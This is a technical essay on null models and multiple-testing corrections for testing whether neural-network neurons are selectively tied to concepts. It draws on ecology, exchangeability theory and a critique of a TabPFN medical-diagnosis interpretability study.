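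A larger matrix can give much stronger evidence. If one of 100 neurons has the top score for all ten concepts, the p-value is 100 × (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸. But that neuron may still follow all ten concepts equally well, so rejecting the within-concept null does not show that any neuron is selective.

An analyst has to shuffle each column separately, because moving whole rows only renames the neurons and cannot change the highest mean, the largest pair effect or any other statistic that doesn't depend on the neurons' names. An analyst can also shuffle within rows, which preserves neuron effects and tests for concept effects or pair effects. This requires scores that are comparable across concepts, so it has the same difficulty with rare and common labels as the all-entries null.

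Under the additive null, some neurons may be more responsive than others and some concepts may be easier to track, but no neuron–concept pair scores higher than expected from these differences. The analyst estimates the neuron, concept and pair effects, shuffles the pair effects, adds them back to the other estimates and recomputes the statistic. The result is approximate because pair effects that sum to zero in each row and column are not exactly exchangeable. If some labels are much rarer than others, shuffling pair effects only within each column is safer. Of the three nulls, the additive one comes closest to testing whether a particular neuron and a particular concept are specifically associated with each other.

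### Null models with fixed totals

Ecologists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Their tables have a row for each species and a column for each site, with a 1 where the species is present. *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) recounts a dispute that began in 1975, when Jared Diamond described pairs of bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago that never shared an island and attributed the pattern to rules of community assembly. In 1979 Connor and Simberloff compared real tables with random ones that had the same row and column totals. Many of the real tables looked much like the random ones, so they concluded that the patterns were not evidence for such rules.

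Fixing the row totals preserves the number of islands each species lives on, and fixing the column totals preserves the number of species on each island. In a neuron–concept table, the row total would be the number of concepts that a neuron follows, and the column total would be the number of neurons that follow a concept.

Gotelli compared nine null models, including the three below, on a table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands. His statistics included the C-score, which measures how strongly species avoid each other. It is the average of (S₁ − Q)(S₂ − Q) over all pairs of species, where S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of islands the two species live on and Q is the number they share. The finches had a C-score of 3.79. Gotelli also applied each null model to artificial tables without species interactions, where a valid test should reject the null about 10% of the time (5% in each direction).

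| What the random tables keep | Their average C-score | One-sided p-value for the finches | Rejections on artificial tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s in the whole table | 7.21 | 1.000 | 76% |
| Species totals | 2.93 | < 0.001 | 8% |
| Species totals and island totals | 2.75 | < 0.001 | 10% |

The choice of null model reverses the conclusion. The finches avoid each other less than expected when compared with freely shuffled tables, but more than expected when the shuffled tables keep the species totals. Free shuffling gives every species about three islands, whereas some real finches are widespread and others live on a single island, and the C-score is sensitive to that difference. A study of neurons could make the same mistake by treating broadly and rarely responsive neurons alike.

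Gotelli used swaps to create tables with the same totals. A swap takes two rows and two columns that have 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other, and moves the 1s to the other diagonal. If we replace each score in the AUC matrix above with a 1 if it is at least 0.90 and a 0 otherwise, only neuron 1 with "outdoors" and neuron 4 with "car" get a 1. The only possible swap pairs neuron 1 with "car" and neuron 4 with "outdoors", which leaves all the totals unchanged.

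Larger tables allow many more swaps, but sampling the possible tables evenly is difficult. *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* (2014) calls the task far from trivial and proposes a faster method. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) warn in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis* that some published algorithms do not produce a truly random sample.

Fixed totals are closely related to the additive null, in which the log-odds of a 1 are a neuron effect plus a concept effect and the entries are otherwise independent. Under this null, the probability of a whole table depends only on its row and column totals, so all tables with the same totals are equally likely. The Rasch model in educational testing has the same form, with the log-odds of a correct answer depending on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (2020) lists checking the fit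 of the Rasch model among the uses of fixed-total tables.

### What an association matrix would need

The ecological method requires converting scores to 1s and 0s, which can discard the effect of interest. With a cutoff of 0.70 in the AUC matrix, neuron 1 has a 1 for all three concepts, neuron 4 for "car" and "outdoors", and neurons 2 and 3 for "outdoors" only. No other table has the same totals, so no swap is possible and the p-value is 1. The pair effect for neuron 4 and "car" is lost because 0.96 and 0.80 both become 1. With a cutoff of 0.90, two tables are possible, so the p-value cannot be below 1/2.

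Methods that keep the original scores avoid the cutoff. Ojala (2011), in *Randomization Algorithms for Assessing the Significance of Data Mining Results*, introduces the problem with made-up food prices in ten shops. Milk and bread prices correlate at 0.93, probably because some shops are cheaper overall. Ojala and colleagues developed algorithms that randomise a table of real numbers while approximately preserving either the distribution of values in each row and column or only their means and variances. These algorithms require entries of a similar kind throughout the table. For columns on different scales, a later version preserves how the entries in each row rank within their columns. That version might suit concepts with very different label frequencies.

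Ecologists also have methods for counts of individual animals. *Null model analysis of species associations using abundance data* (Ulrich and Gotelli, 2010) tested 14 null model algorithms. The best one placed animals in the table one at a time, with probabilities based on the row and column totals, until every total was reached. This method does not carry over directly to AUCs, because an AUC is not made up of individuals that can be placed one at a time.

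A harder problem is that neurons may duplicate one another, and so may concepts. Gotelli and Ulrich generated a random table of 20 species and five sites, and the C-score test found no structure in it. When they placed five copies of the table side by side, the same test gave a p-value below 0.001. A concept list with "dog", "canine" and "pet" could lower the p-value in the same way, because the columns for those concepts would be near-copies. The analyst could merge near-duplicates before testing, or shuffle related concepts as a block.

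The amount of data affects this test, as it does the test for single pairs. Gotelli and Ulrich note that most ecological tables have at most 100 species or sites, and that tests on very large tables reject any null model that did not generate the data. For a layer with thousands of neurons and hundreds of concepts, the estimated size of the pair effects is therefore more informative than the p-value.

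Finally, the totals may already reflect the effect being tested. Critics of Connor and Simberloff argued that if competition makes a species rare, a null model that keeps the species rare already includes the effect of competition. Gotelli and Ulrich accept this risk because they consider false positives worse. The problem can be more serious with neurons, since a neuron that follows only one concept has a low row total because it is selective.

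### Perfect selectivity with exchangeable neurons and concepts

The following counterexample is original and does not come from the literature. Take 100 neurons and three concepts. Each neuron draws one concept at random, independently of the other neurons, and responds to that concept alone. Its score is 1 for that concept and 0 for the other two. Five of the rows might look like this:

| | "dog" | "car" | "beach" |
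|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Although every neuron is perfectly associated with one concept, reordering the rows does not change the joint distribution, because each neuron's concept is drawn in the same way. Reordering the columns does not change it either, because all the concepts are equally likely. The scores within a column are also independent, because each neuron's concept is drawn separately.

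Only independence between a neuron's scores for different concepts fails. A neuron has a 1/3 chance of scoring 1 for "car", but that chance is zero if it scores 1 for "dog". If the three scores were independent, each with a 1/3 chance of being 1, a neuron would follow exactly one concept with probability 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9. About 44 of the 100 neurons would then follow exactly one concept, instead of all of them.

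Shuffling each column separately leaves many neurons with no concept and gives others two or three, so a test that counts neurons with exactly one concept clearly rejects the within-concept null. The test rejects the all-entries null for the same reason. A test with fixed totals, however, detects nothing, because every row total is 1. Every permitted table therefore also gives each neuron exactly one concept, and the p-value for this count is 1.

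Exchangeability of whole rows and columns means only that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, which is true in many networks whatever they have learned. In an ordinary fully connected layer, the initial weights of all neurons usually come from the same random distribution, and training treats every position in the layer alike. The neurons are therefore exchangeable over repeated training runs, even if each becomes a perfect detector. The analyst can make the concepts exchangeable by listing them in random order. Exchangeability in this sense can hold when neurons have strong preferences for concepts, so it cannot serve as the null hypothesis of no preference.

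### The Aldous–Hoover representation

A theorem that David Aldous and Douglas Hoover proved independently around 1980 describes what row-and-column exchangeability does imply. Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, give the version for tables whose rows and columns stand for different things, such as users and films. If such a table is infinite and its distribution does not depend on the order of the rows or of the columns, its entries have the same distribution as

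Xᵢⱼ = F(Uᵢ, Vⱼ, Wᵢⱼ).

Uᵢ is a random number for row i, Vⱼ is one for column j, and Wᵢⱼ is one for the entry where they meet. All are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The function F may itself be random, but it is the same for the whole table. Conversely, every table built this way is exchangeable.

F's inputs resemble the overall level, the neuron effect, the concept effect and the pair effect, but F does not have to add them. It can combine Uᵢ and Vⱼ in any way, including one that creates strong preferences. For example, let F be 1 if Uᵢ and Vⱼ are both below 1/2 or both above it, and 0 otherwise. Neurons and concepts then fall into two types, perhaps animals and vehicles, and each neuron responds only to concepts of its own type. On average, each neuron responds to half the concepts and each concept activates half the neurons, so there are no neuron or concept effects. The preferences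 are entirely in the pair effects, even though the table is exchangeable.

The three nulls correspond to restrictions on F:

- Under the all-entries null, F uses only Wᵢⱼ.
- Under the within-concept null, F uses Vⱼ and Wᵢⱼ but not Uᵢ.
- Under the additive null, F is a sum of an overall level, a function of Uᵢ, a function of Vⱼ and a noise term that depends only on Wᵢⱼ.

The theorem concerns infinite tables, so it does not cover the random assignment of neurons to three concepts. *Sharp Total Variation Bounds for Finitely Exchangeable Arrays* (2014) shows that the representation holds approximately for a finite table that could be part of a larger exchangeable one. But the random assignment cannot be extended by even one concept. If a fourth column were exchangeable with the other three, any three of the four columns would contain exactly one 1 for each neuron. Leaving out a column where a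 neuron has a 0 would leave one 1, so the neuron would have one 1 in total. Leaving out the column with that 1 would then leave only 0s, which is a contradiction.

A no-preference null therefore needs an assumption beyond exchangeable rows and columns. Knauer and Rodner assume that scores are independent across neurons and that, once converted to ranks, they are also independent across each neuron's concepts. The random assignment satisfies the first assumption but not the second.

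## A worked test: searching a tabular model for neurons tied to diagnoses

In a January 2026 study, Knauer and Rodner used these two assumptions to search TabPFN for neurons tied to medical diagnoses. They published their formulas and the scores behind their four main results, so a reader can recompute the p-values and see what each step contributes.

### TabPFN and the hospital records

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Its developers train it once, on synthetic tables, and users apply it to new tables without further training. The user supplies labelled rows and a row whose label is unknown, and the network predicts the missing label in a single pass (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, 2026). A neuron's activation for a patient therefore depends on the labelled rows as well as on the patient's own data.

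Knauer and Rodner used TabPFN 2.0.9, which has 12 layers of 192 neurons, so N is 2,304. Later versions are larger. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 layers of 192 neurons for TabPFN-2.5, or 4,608 neurons, and 24 layers of 512 for TabPFN-3, or 12,288.

The patient data came from MIMIC-IV-ED, which holds emergency-department records from a Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019. It has 353,150 visits for training and 88,287 for testing, each with 64 columns covering the patient's history, demographics, vital signs and complaints. TabPFN predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these two ("critical outcome"), and admission to hospital. The first three are uncommon, so for each one Knauer and Rodner discarded most of the visits where it didn't occur. This left 512 labelled rows for death, 2,712 for intensive care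 and 2,948 for critical outcome. For admission they kept 10,000 rows. TabPFN's predictions had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.88 on the test visits, which matches the best earlier machine-learning results on these tasks.

The concepts were diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases. These codes form a hierarchy in which R stands for signs and symptoms, R57 for shock and R570 for cardiogenic shock. The records contain 24 codes at the top level, 1,239 at the middle level and 5,684 at the most detailed level. All four main results concern top-level codes, so C should be 24.

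### From mutual information to a p-value

The test starts with the mutual information between each neuron's activations and each code's labels. It then replaces each value by a rank. For neuron i and concept j, the tail fraction is

tᵢⱼ = (number of neurons whose mutual information with concept j is at least as high as neuron i's) / N.

A concept's tail fractions range from 1/2,304 for the best neuron to 1 for the worst. If the mutual information values for a concept are independent and identically distributed across neurons, as the first assumption requires, each neuron is equally likely to have any rank. For large N, its tail fraction is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

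The surprisal score is

sᵢⱼ = −ln tᵢⱼ.

Surprisal runs from 0 for the worst neuron to ln 2,304 = 7.74 for the best. The neuron in fifth place scores ln(2,304/5) = 6.13. Under the null, the tail fraction is uniform between 0 and 1, so it falls below e⁻ˣ with probability e⁻ˣ. Surprisal exceeds x exactly when the tail fraction is below e⁻ˣ, so it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

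The selectivity score is the concept's share of the neuron's total surprisal:

selectivityᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢC).

Here the second assumption comes in. If a neuron's C surprisals are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, their shares behave like the pieces of a stick of length 1 that someone breaks at C − 1 random points. The first piece is longer than x only if all C − 1 breaks fall beyond x, and each break does so with probability 1 − x. The p-value for a selectivity of x is therefore

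p = (1 − x)^(C−1).

This is the upper tail of a Beta(1, C − 1) distribution, whose mean is 1/C. With 24 concepts, a neuron has an expected selectivity of 0.042 for each.

Each pair now has two p-values, the tail fraction itself and the selectivity p-value. With N × C pairs there are 2NC p-values in all, or 110,592 for 24 concepts. Knauer and Rodner take the smaller p-value of each pair and apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by the number of tests:

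p_comb = 2NC × min(tᵢⱼ, (1 − selectivityᵢⱼ)^(C−1)), with a ceiling of 1.

A Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. It works even if the tests depend on one another, but only if each of the 110,592 p-values is valid.

### The four main results

For each prediction task, Knauer and Rodner plotted every pair by surprisal and selectivity and looked at the Pareto front, the pairs that no other pair beats on both scores. They then rescaled both scores to the same range and reported the pair on the front with the highest sum. The ranks in the table are recalculated from the surprisal scores.

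| Task | Neuron | Concept | Rank among 2,304 neurons | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 113 in layer 12 | Q, congenital malformations | 5th | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission | 49 in layer 8 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 78 in layer 9 | V, transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
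| Critical outcome | 62 in layer 1 | V, transport accidents | 1st | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs are significant at the 0.05 level. Knauer and Rodner call this the first evidence that some neurons in a tabular foundation model have moderate, statistically significant saliency and selectivity for high-level concepts. They use "saliency" to mean a strong association, measured by surprisal. Most neurons had neither saliency nor selectivity.

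They also listed the three input columns that shared the most information with each neuron among visits with the code. For neuron 49, these were recent hospitalisations, oxygen saturation and the triage urgency score. From these, they suggest that the neuron may encode signs of a chest injury from a transport accident. The same columns would also help to predict admission for many other patients, so supporting that reading would require comparing them with the top columns of other neurons.

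For comparison, Knauer and Rodner also selected one neuron per concept with two kinds of sparse probe, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from activations. The resulting pairs fell short of the Pareto front. The probes could at best have matched the front, because the exhaustive search covered every pair they could select.

Knauer and Rodner acknowledge several limits. The p-values are valid only for large N and assume independent scores, so they do not account for scarce data, the grouping of neurons into layers or the hierarchy of codes. Two tasks gave no significant result, perhaps because death in hospital depends on several interacting factors rather than on single diagnoses. Ranking reduces statistical power, so selectivity effectively decides which pairs are significant. They found no grandmother cells, since no selectivity exceeded 0.73.

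The checks that follow are original calculations from the published formulas and scores.

### Ranks that can never be significant

The third limit prevents a surprisal score from ever reaching significance, however closely the neuron follows the concept. The smallest possible tail fraction is 1/N, which the correction turns into 2NC × 1/N = 2C. With 24 concepts, this is 48, which is capped at 1. Neuron 62, for example, ranks first of all neurons for transport accidents but has a corrected p-value of 1.00.

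Adding patients or using a larger network would not lower the minimum of 48. N cancels out of the calculation, so the minimum would be the same for the best of TabPFN-3's 12,288 neurons. Even testing a single concept without the factor of 2 would give N × 1/N = 1.

This is because some neuron always ranks first. If the analyst replaced the 24 codes with coin flips, each column would still have a top neuron with a surprisal of 7.74. A tail fraction is a sound way to describe where a neuron ranks among the others, but when an analyst searches all the neurons and picks the top one, its rank is no evidence that its association is real. Such evidence requires an outside comparison, such as scores from shuffled labels.

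### The smaller and the larger p-value

Taking the smaller of the two p-values fits a different claim from the one Knauer and Rodner make. Suppose a pair has p-values of 0.60 for saliency and 0.000001 for selectivity. Doubling the smaller one gives 0.000002, which is good evidence against the hypothesis that the neuron is neither salient nor selective. The combined value doesn't show which of the two properties the neuron has, though here the evidence clearly comes from selectivity alone.

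To claim that a neuron is both salient and selective, the analyst has to reject the hypothesis that it lacks at least one of these properties. The p-value for this test is the larger of the two, 0.60. This controls false positives because a neuron that lacks saliency will have a saliency p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, so the larger p-value can't fall below 0.05 more often than that. The same holds for a neuron that lacks selectivity. The analyst doesn't need to double this p-value, because the claim requires both results to be significant, not just the better one.

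For neuron 113, the larger p-value is its tail fraction of 5/2,304, or 0.0022. Multiplying by the 55,296 pairs in the search gives 120, so the corrected p-value is 1, as it is for the other three pairs. With this way of measuring saliency, no pair in any network could support the joint claim after correction.

### An uninformative neuron with a tiny p-value

The remaining p-value, for selectivity, depends entirely on the assumption that a neuron's surprisals for different concepts are independent. Ranking within each concept removes differences between concepts but keeps differences between neurons, so the test has the same weakness as the within-concept null.

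Suppose there are 20 concepts. A neuron has a tail fraction of 0.99 for 19 of them, so almost every other neuron follows these concepts at least as well. For the remaining concept its tail fraction is 0.61. The calculation runs as follows:

- Surprisal for each of the 19 concepts: −ln 0.99 = 0.010, or 0.191 in total.
- Surprisal for the remaining concept: −ln 0.61 = 0.494.
- Selectivity for that concept: 0.494 / 0.685 = 0.72.
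- Selectivity p-value: 0.279¹⁹, or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹.
- Corrected p-value: 2 × 2,304 × 20 × 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 0.0000026.

The neuron's selectivity is almost as high as neuron 113's, and its corrected p-value, about 3 in a million, is similar. Yet 61% of all neurons are associated with the concept at least as strongly. The high selectivity comes from dividing one small number by a sum of even smaller ones.

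This happens when the neurons rank differently on one concept than on the rest. Low scores on every concept would not alone cause it, because they would roughly cancel in the division. A very rare diagnosis can produce a different ranking, because with only a few positive cases the estimated mutual information is mostly noise. In the example, any tail fraction below about 0.80 on the twentieth concept would be significant, so if that ranking is random, the neuron has about an 80% chance of a false "selective" result.

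If the other 19 concepts ranked the neurons in the same order, the roughly 23 neurons in the bottom 1% would produce at least 18 such results on average. The neuron ranked last would have a surprisal of 0 for each of those 19 concepts. Unless it also ranked last for the twentieth, its selectivity would be 1 and its p-value 0, so it would count as a perfect grandmother cell despite being the least informative neuron in the network.

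Real rankings do not agree that closely, but there is good reason to think they are related. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective rank of TabPFN's layers, which is roughly the number of independent signals among the neurons. It drops from about 40 in the first two layers to about 10 in the third. If 192 neurons are mostly mixtures of ten signals, a neuron's 24 associations all follow from about ten mixing weights and can hardly be 24 independent draws.

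The first assumption is also doubtful, because the test ranks neurons from all 12 layers together. Biloš and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer to predict the same label as TabPFN. Averaged over 49 datasets, their accuracy was near chance for most of the network, then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between the ninth and tenth layers. These classifiers predicted TabPFN's targets rather than diagnoses, but a jump this large makes it unlikely that the scores of neurons in early and late layers come from the same distribution.

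The published scores show that both significant neurons, like the made-up one, have a much lower average surprisal for their other concepts than the 1 that the null predicts. Neuron 113's surprisal of 6.13 for one concept is 73% of its total, so the total is 8.40. That leaves 2.27 for the other 23 concepts, an average of 0.10, which corresponds to about 2,090th place out of 2,304. Neuron 49 averages 0.15 for its other concepts, which corresponds to about 1,970th place.

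Unlike the made-up neuron, these two also rank near the top for one code. They could be real specialists or weak neurons that happen to rank high for a rare code. Suppose that 5% of the neurons, or 115, are weak on most codes, and that the rankings for three rare codes are random. One of these neurons would then reach the top seven for one of these codes about once on average (115 × 3 × 7/2,304). Knauer and Rodner do not report how often codes Q and V occur, so their results cannot rule out this explanation.

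The selectivity score depends on how a neuron ranks against other neurons, so it can also be high for one concept when the neuron carries more information about another. Mutual information with a label cannot exceed the uncertainty in the label itself, which is 0.03 for a code on 0.5% of visits and 0.61 for a code on 30% of visits. A neuron could rank fifth for the rare code with a value of 0.002 and 2,000th for the common code with 0.01. Its surprisals would be 6.13 and 0.14, even though its activation carries five times as much information about the common code.

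### A discrepancy in the printed p-values

The p-values in the results table do not follow from the stated formula with 24 concepts:

| Task | Selectivity | Printed p-value | Recalculated with C = 24 | C that fits the printed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.73 | 0.0000021 | 0.000000009 | about 20 |
| Admission | 0.62 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 | about 18 |
| Death in hospital | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.003 | about 16 |
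| Critical outcome | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | anything up to 34 |

Rounding does not explain the discrepancy, because with 24 concepts any selectivity that rounds to 0.73 gives a value between 6 and 14 in a billion, far below the printed value of about 2 in a million.

Some codes may have been missing from the records for a particular task, which would reduce C. But the number of codes that fits does not simply rise with the number of labelled rows. It is 20 for intensive care, which has 2,712 rows, and 18 for admission, which has 10,000. The discrepancy remains unexplained.

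The number of concepts, C, affects the conclusions because it appears in the formula's exponent. With 24 concepts, any selectivity above 0.47 is significant, so the result for death in hospital would also be significant, raising the number of tasks with significant results from two of four to three. A study that uses this formula should report C for each task.

### What the results support

The scores are still useful as descriptions. In the intensive-care task, neuron 113 has the fifth-highest mutual information with congenital malformations and ranks low for most other diagnoses, so it is a reasonable candidate for closer study. The small selectivity p-values are also evidence against the model of independent, identically distributed scores, although that model was already implausible.

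The results do not show that the association with congenital malformations is stronger than shuffled labels would produce, or that it would appear in other patients. There is also no sign of replication across the four tasks, since code V is the reported concept in three of them but with a different neuron in a different layer each time. However, Knauer and Rodner reported only one neuron–concept pair per task, so the same neuron may have scored well in several tasks without being listed.

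Gupta and colleagues, who altered TabPFN-2.5's activations in their experiments, describe the evidence for selective neurons as correlational. They also studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different columns or rows. Two heads in the first layer focused equally narrowly on a few inputs, but disabling one clearly changed the predictions, while disabling the other had almost no effect. A selective response is therefore not enough to show that the network depends on a component.

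### The same search with shuffled labels

Three months later, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) presented an interactive tool that replaces the derived distributions with a permutation test. Saliency is now the mutual information, rescaled from 0 to 1, and selectivity is a concept's share of the neuron's total saliency. To simulate the null, the tool applies the same shuffle of visits to all codes, so each visit's set of diagnoses stays together. It then corrects for the number of neuron–concept pairs.

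This solves the problem with the ranks, because a saliency score can now be compared with scores from unrelated labels. It also removes the assumption that diagnoses are independent of each other. In TabPFN-2.5, fewer than 1% of the neurons (at most 46 of 4,608) were significant.

Congenital malformations and transport accidents do not appear on the new Pareto fronts, which include codes for heart failure, depressive episodes, cancers, obesity and disorders of fluid balance. Knauer and colleagues also changed the model, the scores and the data, so this is not a clean failure to replicate. They removed training patients who also appeared in the test set, which left 352 labelled rows for death in hospital instead of 512, and they dropped low- and mid-level codes with fewer than 100 cases.

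One new finding is that neuron 162 in the first layer is associated with E87, a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders. Its saliency is 0.12 lower for E86 (volume depletion) than for E87, even though a single input column covers both conditions. Comparing two closely related diagnoses this way is more specific than reporting a high overall selectivity score.

Two problems remain. Knauer and colleagues combine the saliency and selectivity p-values with a Bonferroni correction, which suits a claim that at least one of the properties is present, not that both are. They also state the null as independence but explain it as "no neuron is preferentially associated with any concept", which is a different hypothesis. The difference affects the selectivity test because a neuron's saliencies are all close to zero in shuffled data, and shares of such small numbers vary widely. These shares do not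 represent those of a neuron that is informative about many diagnoses but favours none.

### A repaired test

A test for the claim that a neuron is both associated with a diagnosis and specific to it could keep the shuffled labels and change the rest of the procedure:

1. The analyst gives TabPFN the same labelled rows for every prediction and measures activations only on test visits. The labelled rows are unsuitable because, as Biloš and colleagues describe, the network mixes information between them, so their activations are not separate observations.
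2. On patients who take no further part in the test, the analyst drops neurons with constant activations and codes with too few cases. For a constant neuron, mutual information is zero for every concept, so the share in *ConceptTracer* is 0/0.
3. For each pair, the analyst computes the mutual information, subtracts its average over many shuffles and divides by its standard deviation over those shuffles. Noise then has about the same size for rare and common codes.
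4. The analyst subtracts the neuron effect and the concept effect from these standardised scores, which leaves the pair effect.
5. For each shuffle, the analyst moves a patient's complete label rows, for all visits and all codes, to another patient with the same number of visits, and repeats the scoring.
6. The analyst computes one p-value for the standardised score and one for the pair effect, each against the highest value in every shuffled dataset to allow for the search, and reports the larger of the two.

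Shuffling whole patients matters here because the 88,287 test visits come from only 65,169 people, so 23,118 visits (26%) are repeat visits. *ConceptTracer* shuffles single visits instead. Shuffling takes little compute because TabPFN never receives the diagnosis labels, so its activations stay the same and the analyst has to run the network only once.

Three made-up neurons show how the two p-values work together. The concept effects are zero, and each neuron has the same standardised score for the other 23 codes.

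| Neuron | Score for Q | Score for each other code | Pair effect for Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | neither association nor preference |
| Broadly informative | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | association without preference |
| Specialised | 9.0 | 2.0 | 6.7 | association and preference |

Only the specialised neuron can pass the test. Under a selectivity score, the uninformative neuron's share of the total would be 100%, but it no longer stands out because subtraction does not magnify small numbers as division does. The broadly informative neuron has a tiny p-value for association but a large one for preference, so the larger p-value rules it out.

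*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses several of these steps on a different kind of network. It introduces CUTTIE, a procedure for finding groups of neurons that carry information about a network's prediction target, and applies it to a model that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible that DNA is in different cell types. The analysis removes neurons with constant scores, subtracts the part of the response shared by all cell types, and uses separate data for training the network, grouping the neurons and computing the p-values.

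CUTTIE also deals with neurons that duplicate one another. It arranges a layer's neurons in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, single neurons at the bottom and highly correlated neurons close together. The analyst tests a group only after rejecting the null for the larger group that contains it. CUTTIE multiplies the p-value for a group of G neurons by M/G, where M is the number of neurons in the layer, so the correction rises from none for the whole layer to a factor of M for a single neuron. This keeps the family-wise error rate at the chosen level if each p-value is valid.

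Each CUTTIE test checks whether a group of neurons adds information about a diagnosis beyond what the rest of the layer provides. If a layer of TabPFN has only about ten independent signals among its 192 neurons, hardly any single neuron will add much, and a diagnosis is more likely to have a detectable tie to a group than to a single neuron. The repaired test avoids this problem because it measures each neuron's own association with the diagnosis, but it can't show whether other neurons carry the same information.

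The repaired test shuffles whole rows, which removes every association and simulates a network with no ties to any diagnosis, so its p-value for the pair effect is only approximate for a network in which some neurons are broadly informative. Standardised scores also tend to grow with the number of cases, so a neuron that follows all codes equally well can score higher for a common one. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison with AUC, which does not grow with the number of cases, and resample whole patients to get a confidence interval for the pair effect. If neuron 113 is specific to congenital malformations, its interval should lie clearly above zero for both standardised scores and AUC.

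## Testing thousands of pairs and reporting the best one

TabPFN's 2,304 neurons and the 24 top-level diagnosis codes form 55,296 pairs. Knauer and Rodner also searched the two lower levels of codes, so they picked each of their main results from about 16 million pairs. Correcting for all of these pairs, while still computing selectivity over 24 codes, reproduces their printed p-values to within rounding. Even among the 55,296 top-level pairs, if no neuron were related to any diagnosis and every p-value were valid, about 5%, or 2,765, would have a p-value below 0.05. In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford reported brain activity in a dead salmon to argue for correcting such searches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their study.

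Correlation between neurons doesn't change the average of 2,765 false positives, but it does change the spread around that average. If all 2,304 neurons were copies of one another, each diagnosis would produce either 2,304 false positives or none. With 24 independent diagnoses, the analyst would find no false positives in 29% of datasets and thousands in the rest.

### The null for one pair and the null for all of them

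Each of the 55,296 top-level pairs has its own pair-independence null, and the global null is that all of them are true. Rejecting the global null shows that at least one pair is associated, but not which one. Suppose 4,000 pairs have a p-value below 0.05, and only one shuffled dataset in 1,000 produces that many. The global null is then implausible, but chance could account for about 2,700 of the 4,000, and the count does not show which ones. To name a pair, such as neuron 113 and congenital malformations, the analyst has to reject that pair's own null at a threshold that accounts for all the pairs tested.

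There are two common ways to measure errors across many tests. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calculates that this rate is already 0.64 for 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. If the global null is true, the two rates are equal, because every rejection is false. Otherwise the false discovery rate is more lenient. For example, if 25 of 500 reported pairs are false, only 5% of the rejections are wrong, but the list still counts as a family-wise error.

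Reporting the top of a ranking without a test controls neither rate. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* shows this with simulated DNA sequences and a layer of 32 neurons, 16 of which carry information about the prediction target. The 16 neurons with the strongest average activation included an uninformative one in almost every simulated dataset, and only about half of the informative ones. More data did not help, because average activation was unrelated to the target. CUTTIE made a false rejection in about 5% of the datasets.

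The same study notes that errors also add up across layers. Testing each of TabPFN's 12 layers separately at the 0.05 level would guarantee only that the family-wise error rate for the whole network is at most 0.60.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The standard corrections start from a list of m p-values:

- **Bonferroni:** The analyst rejects every null with a p-value of at most 0.05/m.
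- **Holm:** The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg:** The analyst sorts the p-values in the same way and finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × 0.05/m. The analyst then rejects that null and all those with smaller p-values.
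- **Benjamini–Yekutieli:** The analyst follows the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure after dividing its thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

These are the thresholds for six made-up p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| 0.0085 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| 0.0120 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
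| 0.0200 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| 0.0400 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| 0.6000 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| Nulls rejected | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate no matter how the tests depend on one another. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively dependent, while Benjamini–Yekutieli does so under any dependence, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains. Tests of neuron–concept pairs can easily violate positive dependence. If every photograph shows either a dog or a car, a neuron's AUC for "car" is 1 minus its AUC for "dog", so a neuron that scores high for one by chance must score low for the other.

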